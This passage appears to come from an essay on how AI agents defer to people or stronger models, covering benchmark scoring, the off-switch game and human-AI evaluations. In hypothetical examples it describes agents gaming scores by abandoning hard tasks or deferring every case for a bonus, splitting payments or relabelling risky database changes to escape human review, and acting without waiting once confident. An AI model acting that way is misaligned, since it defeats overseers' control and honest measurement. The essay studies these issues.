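An agent can also hand its work to a more capable model. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives a rule for a small model that can do this partway through an answer. If the stronger model is right with probability q, handing over costs γ and an error carries a penalty of L, the small model should hand over at the last step when its chance of being right is below q − γ/L. The same threshold applies when handing over to a fallible person. Earlier in the answer, the threshold is slightly higher because handing over also saves the cost of finishing. In a small test with two open coding models, handing over partway gave better results for the same cost than deciding only after a complete answer.

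The formula is the same whether the helper is a stronger model or a person, but one can't always replace the other. A stronger model can make up for a lack of skill or knowledge, but it can't supply what someone meant by "quick" if they never wrote it down. HiL-Bench's blockers involve this kind of missing information, so a stronger model with the same files would also have to ask. In "Act or Escalate?", by contrast, a better forecaster of hotel cancellations could replace the person.

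When an agent lacks the skill for a task, escalating to a stronger model will often have a lower expected cost than escalating to a person. Suppose a person is right 95% of the time and asking them costs a quarter as much as an error, while a stronger model is right 90% of the time and asking it costs a fiftieth as much as an error. If an error costs 1, the expected cost is 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 for the person and 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.12 for the model, so an agent that follows the formula would never call the person.

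## Would rewarding deferral produce assistants?

An agent can therefore follow the deferral formula perfectly and still leave people out of decisions. Anyone who hopes that rewarding deferral will keep people involved has to explain why most systems wouldn't end up this way.

The hope that rewarding deferral would produce assistants rests on an argument about incentives. Kalai and colleagues point out that developers use test scores to select training data, architectures and algorithms, as well as to compare finished models. Scoring models on accuracy therefore favours guessing at every stage. Giving credit for declining or asking would instead favour models that do so when unsure, as a reliable human assistant would.

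Kalai and colleagues want more reliable answers, and they don't claim that people would make more of the decisions. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson has argued for a larger human role. In a passage quoted in *Income Inequality, Cause and Cure* (2022), he writes that workers lose economic and political bargaining power as machines become better substitutes for them, but keep it when machines extend what people can do. He sees "excess incentives for automation rather than augmentation" among technologists, executives and policymakers. Tests that give no credit for involving a person could be one such incentive.

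The case for rewarding deferral combines two claims, that models will learn to recognise their limits and that such models will leave decisions to people. The training experiments partly support the first claim, since small models declined to answer more often when wrong answers lost marks, though not always on the right questions.

It is harder to tell whether public scores influence large developers in the same way. Kalai and colleagues showed that a penalty for errors would make a consistency check look worth adopting, but they didn't follow any developer's decision to adopt one. AA-Omniscience allows a rough before-and-after comparison, because Artificial Analysis added it to its Intelligence Index in January 2026. In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview had a hallucination rate of 88%. By November 2026, the rate was 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The questions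 had changed, but Claude Fable 5.1 had similar rates on the old and new sets (73% and 69%), so the new questions probably don't explain the drop.

Anthropic's models were in the same index, yet on the original questions Fable 5.1 had a higher rate than the older Claude 4.1 Opus. Google may have been responding to the index, to customer complaints or to its own tests. Only a developer's account of why it chose one model version over another could distinguish between these explanations.

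### How current tests score stopping

If scores do influence development, the current ones give agents little reason to stop and no reason to consult a person. Version 5.0.1 of the index combines nine tests, and as Artificial Analysis describes them, none includes a real or simulated person the model could ask.

| Test | Weight | Result if the model stops or declines |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase (office projects) | 15% | No credit specified |
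| FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to software) | 15% | Zero if the unfinished work fails any essential check |
| Terminal-Bench-Science and Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work at a command line) | 25% | Zero unless the work passes every check |
| CritPt v2 and HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | 20% | Zero |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 10% | Zero |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 5% | Better than a wrong answer |
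| GDP.pdf (questions on long documents) | 5% | Zero unless the answer meets every criterion |
| AutomationBench-AA (jobs in business software) | 5% | Credit for the objectives already achieved |

A mistake clearly costs more than stopping only in the non-hallucination rate and AutomationBench-AA, which together make up 10% of the index.

AA-Briefcase gives an agent tasks from projects that last several weeks, with emails, chat logs and spreadsheets to search. According to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026), the files are fragmented, messy and often contradictory, as they would be in real work. An employee who found two conflicting budgets would ask a colleague which one was current, but the agent's instructions forbid contact with the user and require it to record its assumptions when it submits the work. The agent also has a tool for giving up, but may use it only if the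 task is impossible, for example because an input is missing, and not "to escape difficulty". So when a single question would supply a missing figure, the agent has to guess or abandon the task.

A model that gives up on a Briefcase task presumably earns nothing on the content checks, since a check fails when the required material is missing. The launch article lists "producing no deliverable at all" among the typical failures of weaker models. Even the leading model at launch, Claude Fable 5, passed every check on only 3% of the tasks. A warning that the work might contain mistakes would nearly always have been accurate, but the published scoring rules give no general credit for such warnings.

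AutomationBench-AA does more to reward restraint. Each task has objectives to achieve and guardrails, which the agent must not break. The score is the share of objectives achieved, or zero if the agent breaks any guardrail. Suppose an agent has achieved four of five objectives and can certainly achieve the fifth, but with a probability v of breaking a guardrail. Stopping scores 0.8 and continuing scores 1 − v on average, so the agent should stop if v is above 20%. With 19 of 20 objectives achieved, the limit is 5%. But an agent that hasn't achieved any objectives already has a score of zero, so the score gives it no reason to hold back, however great the risk.

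Harvey LAB-AA, a legal test outside the index, also penalizes mistakes without making it worthwhile to stop. An agent scores zero on the main measure if its work contains a serious fabrication, such as a contract clause that doesn't exist, or if it abandons the task. An agent with any chance of producing perfect documents should therefore submit them. Artificial Analysis also reports the number of fabrications per task but leaves out abandoned tasks, so an agent could improve that figure by giving up on the hardest ones.

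Until September 2026 the index included a simulated customer in τ³-Banking, a banking test with a weight of 5%. The test scored the final state of the bank's records instead of the conversation. Asking the customer a question earned no points by itself, but it could raise the score by helping the agent make the right change to an account. This scoring is harder to exploit than a bonus for each question. Artificial Analysis then replaced the test in the index with AutomationBench-AA, but it still runs τ³-Banking separately.

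### Better models hand over less

Suppose that developers did start to optimize for deferral. A sensible reward pays for good judgement about when to hand over, and a more capable model has less reason to do so. In the earlier example with three types of case, the best policy passed 20 cases in 100 to the expert. Here is the same example with an improved model:

| Type | Cases | Old model right | New model right | Expert right |
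|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 95% | 98% | 90% |
| B | 20 | 70% | 96% | 95% |
| C | 20 | 60% | 90% | 50% |

The new model is more likely than the expert to be right on every type of case, so the best policy now defers nothing. Right answers rise from 88 to 96, while the expert's share of the cases falls from 20% to zero. Full marks on the net score likewise require answering every question correctly, without abstaining.

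Agents' questions to users have already changed in a similar way. When Zhang and colleagues tested agents on telecom support, GPT-6 Astra asked fewer than a third as many questions as the older GPT-4.1 and gained much more from the answers.

Deferral may never disappear. Kalai and colleagues expect some questions to remain unanswerable however capable models become, such as those about birthdays that appear in no public source. A person can sometimes supply the missing fact, especially when it is their own preference. But supplying a fact is a smaller role than making the decision. A clerk may tell an agent which of two budgets is current while the agent decides everything else.

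This outcome needn't trouble someone who only wants fewer errors, but it matters to people who value human decisions for other reasons, including Brynjolfsson's concern about bargaining power. There is also a practical reason for caution, because the new model's advantage over the expert on type B is only one percentage point and could easily disappear when a clinic changes its scanner or a company changes its software. The expert is the person most likely to notice that loss, so a rule that removes the expert over such a small margin makes the loss harder to detect.

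### Fewer questions and longer runs

A model that asks for help at the right moments is also easier to leave alone. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of its steps and any mistake ruins the task. It completes 100 steps without a mistake 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37% of the time. If it recognises 90% of its mistakes in advance and asks a person who always gives the right answer, the error rate falls to 0.1% per step:

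| Steps in the task | Success without asking | Success with 90% of errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% |

The task length at which the agent succeeds half the time rises from 69 steps to 693. Real agents can sometimes repair their mistakes, and their errors tend to come in clusters, so the exact figures would differ. But an employer who wouldn't leave the first agent to work through a 100-step task might well leave the second to do it.

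The person's workload changes even more. If the agent also asks about 5% of the steps it would have got right, it asks roughly six questions per 100 steps. If dealing with a question takes as long as checking a step, someone who used to check all 100 steps could supervise 17 such agents. That person still makes real decisions, but sees only the roughly 6% of the work that the agents choose to ask about.

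The remaining mistakes are ones the agents didn't suspect, and nobody is looking for them. They average 0.1 per run, or 1.7 across the 17 runs. A person who checked every step would also miss some mistakes, but could find ones the agent didn't suspect.

Artificial Analysis explicitly states the aim of avoiding human checks in AA-AnalystAgent, a data analysis test outside the index. An agent gets credit for a question only if it answers correctly in all five attempts, because an analyst agent is "only useful if its answers hold up without re-checking". An agent that was right 90% of the time on every question, with independent errors, would score only 59%. It could raise that score by becoming more consistent, which would give its employer less reason to have anyone check its work.

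Zhu and Cai propose widening an agent's scope only where there is evidence that it operates within limits, that its failures can be detected and safely reversed, and that people can exercise well-judged control. They warn against treating a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, as a measure of how long it can safely run unattended. Reliable escalation would count as part of the evidence they require, so a good deferral score would be a reason to give an agent more independence.

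Whether this counts against rewarding deferral depends on what the company would have done otherwise. If it was going to run agents unattended anyway, agents that escalate well are safer. But if it kept a person in charge because its agents escalated poorly, better escalation could end that person's job.

### Being sure and being allowed

Most of the tests described so far measure whether a model is uncertain about its answer. But an agent may need to ask even when it is confident. An accounts assistant can be certain that an invoice is correct and still have no authority to pay it. Zhu and Cai therefore treat competence and delegated authority as separate properties. A company may give a weak model more access to its systems than a strong one. Showing that an agent called the right software tool doesn't show that anyone authorized the action.

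Doubt about what a person wants is different again, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied it in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). In their model, a robot is considering an action whose value to a person, U, may be positive or negative. The robot is uncertain about U, while the person knows it. The robot has three options:

- act at once, which is worth E[U], the average of U under the robot's beliefs;
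- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
- propose the action and wait, so that the person can either allow it or switch the robot off.

A person who judges perfectly allows the action only if U is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. This is never less than the value of acting or of switching off, so the robot has a reason to let the person control the off switch even without being ordered to.

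In an invented case, the action is worth +10 if the person wants it and −10 if not:

| Robot's confidence that the person wants the action | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The robot gains less from waiting as it becomes surer of what the person wants, and even a small penalty for waiting eventually outweighs the gain. With a penalty of 0.2, the robot acts alone once it is more than 98% sure.

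People also make mistakes. If the person misjudges the action with probability e, and the robot believes with probability q that the person wants it, waiting is worth 10(q − e) and acting is worth 10(2q − 1). Waiting is then better only if 1 − e is greater than q, meaning the person is more likely to judge correctly than the robot. This is the rule for learning to defer, with the person's wishes in place of the right answer. The objection about better models therefore applies here too, since a robot that predicts people's wishes well enough has no reason to consult them.

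A robot that overestimates how well it can predict them behaves the same way. If it is 99% sure but right only 70% of the time, it acts alone and gains 4 on average, when waiting would have gained 6.8 after subtracting the penalty for waiting. Training for calibration would help, as it does with factual answers.

An agent can be well calibrated and still lack permission to act. If a manager has told it not to send payments, that instruction holds even if the agent correctly predicts that the manager would approve a particular payment. In the off-switch game, the robot defers because the person has useful information. An employee also needs permission for other reasons, such as accountability for the money.

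A test of whether an agent asks for permission would need tasks that the agent can do well but isn't authorized to finish, and it would give credit only if the agent stopped and asked. It would also need otherwise identical tasks that the agent is authorized to finish, to penalize an agent that asked every time. A more capable model would have no reason to ask less often on such a test, because its skill doesn't affect whether it has permission. AutomationBench-AA's guardrails could cover part of this by penalizing an agent that oversteps, but the scoring gives no credit for asking.

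Such a test would not cover people who never gave their permission, however well a system scored on it. Zhu and Cai distinguish the person who delegates a task from the people affected by the results. A landlord can authorize an agent to reject rental applications, but the applicants have had no say in that and need some way to contest the decision.

### Keeping people in the decision

Testers who want people to keep a larger role could reduce the penalty for deferring, or even reward it. If each deferral earns a bonus of s, and there is no penalty for using the person's time, the best policy is to defer when a + s is greater than p, where a and p are again the chances that the person and the model are right. Suppose the person is right 90% of the time and the model 95%. A bonus above 0.05 makes the model defer, which loses five right answers per 100 such cases. If the next model is right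 99% of the time, the bonus has to exceed 0.09. To keep the person's share constant, testers would therefore have to raise the bonus as models improve, and more right answers would be lost.

A model could also easily collect a bonus for deferring by deferring every case, much as Granite stopped answering when the reward for abstaining was 0.3. Or it could pass each case to the person with a recommendation. People often follow such recommendations, including wrong ones, as they did with the Serengeti pictures, so the model would earn the bonus while still making most of the decisions.

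A fixed rule could instead require a person to decide every high-stakes case, such as any payment above 10,000 dollars. The rule doesn't depend on the agent's confidence, so it continues to apply as models improve. If the model is right 95% of the time and the person 90%, having the person decide 20 cases in 100 results in one fewer right answer on average, which may be acceptable for the sake of accountability.

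The weak point is how the rule defines a high-stakes case. An agent that is rewarded more for finishing quickly could split a payment of 15,000 dollars in two, or describe a risky change to a database as routine maintenance. The person's decision can also become a formality. Zhu and Cai caution that having a takeover button doesn't prove that anyone has effective control. A tester could check this by planting errors. If a reviewer approves or rejects every high-stakes payment but stops only two of ten planted errors, the review is nearly worthless even though the human share is 100%.

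*AI Should Not Be an Imitation Game*, a position paper by Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), makes the more ambitious proposal of replacing tests of models alone with "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI systems solve tasks together. *UpBench* (2025), which describes a test built from freelance jobs, says these evaluations aim to measure how much a system adds to what people can do, how understandable it is and how well it collaborates.

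The result depends heavily on what the tester compares the pair with. Here are three invented systems, with scores out of 100:

| System | Model alone | Person alone | Together | Gain over the person | Gain over the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 65 | 80 | 15 | 10 |
| Stronger model | 90 | 65 | 91 | 26 | 1 |
| Original, held back when alone | 60 | 65 | 80 | 15 | 15 |

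The stronger model scores highest on the joint score and on the gain over the person, although the person adds only one point to what it could do alone. Developers who optimized either figure could end up with a system that does nearly all the work while someone watches. The last column is higher for pairs whose members each contribute something the other lacks, which is closer to what supporters of an assistive role want. But the stronger model comes last on this measure, even though that pair produces the best work. The third system comes first, and it differs from the original only in doing worse when no person is present. A developer could therefore raise this score by deliberately weakening the system's solo performance.

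Testers could make this harder by running the solo tests themselves and publishing all three scores. They would also have to specify who takes part, because a developer can increase the gain over the person working alone by recruiting beginners. Participants' own ratings would be an unreliable substitute for these scores. *UpBench* cites a 2020 study by Honeycutt and colleagues to show that letting people give feedback to a system can lower their trust in it even when its accuracy improves.

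*CentaurEval* (2025) compares people alone, AI alone and the two together on programming problems designed to show what collaboration adds. Of the 15 best-performing participants, 12 said they relied on the AI for strategy as well as for carrying out their ideas, and experts who analysed the logs saw the same pattern. This suggests people can have a substantial role in such a partnership. The strategic help may not have caused the high scores, because stronger programmers may be better at using it.

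Tests with people are slow and expensive, and developers want results for every new version of a model. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) says these difficulties can be overcome and are comparable in scale to problems the field has already solved. Simulated participants would be cheaper, but developers would then optimize their models to work with simulated people. That could mislead them, since one of Zhang and colleagues' results reversed when the simulated user behaved differently.
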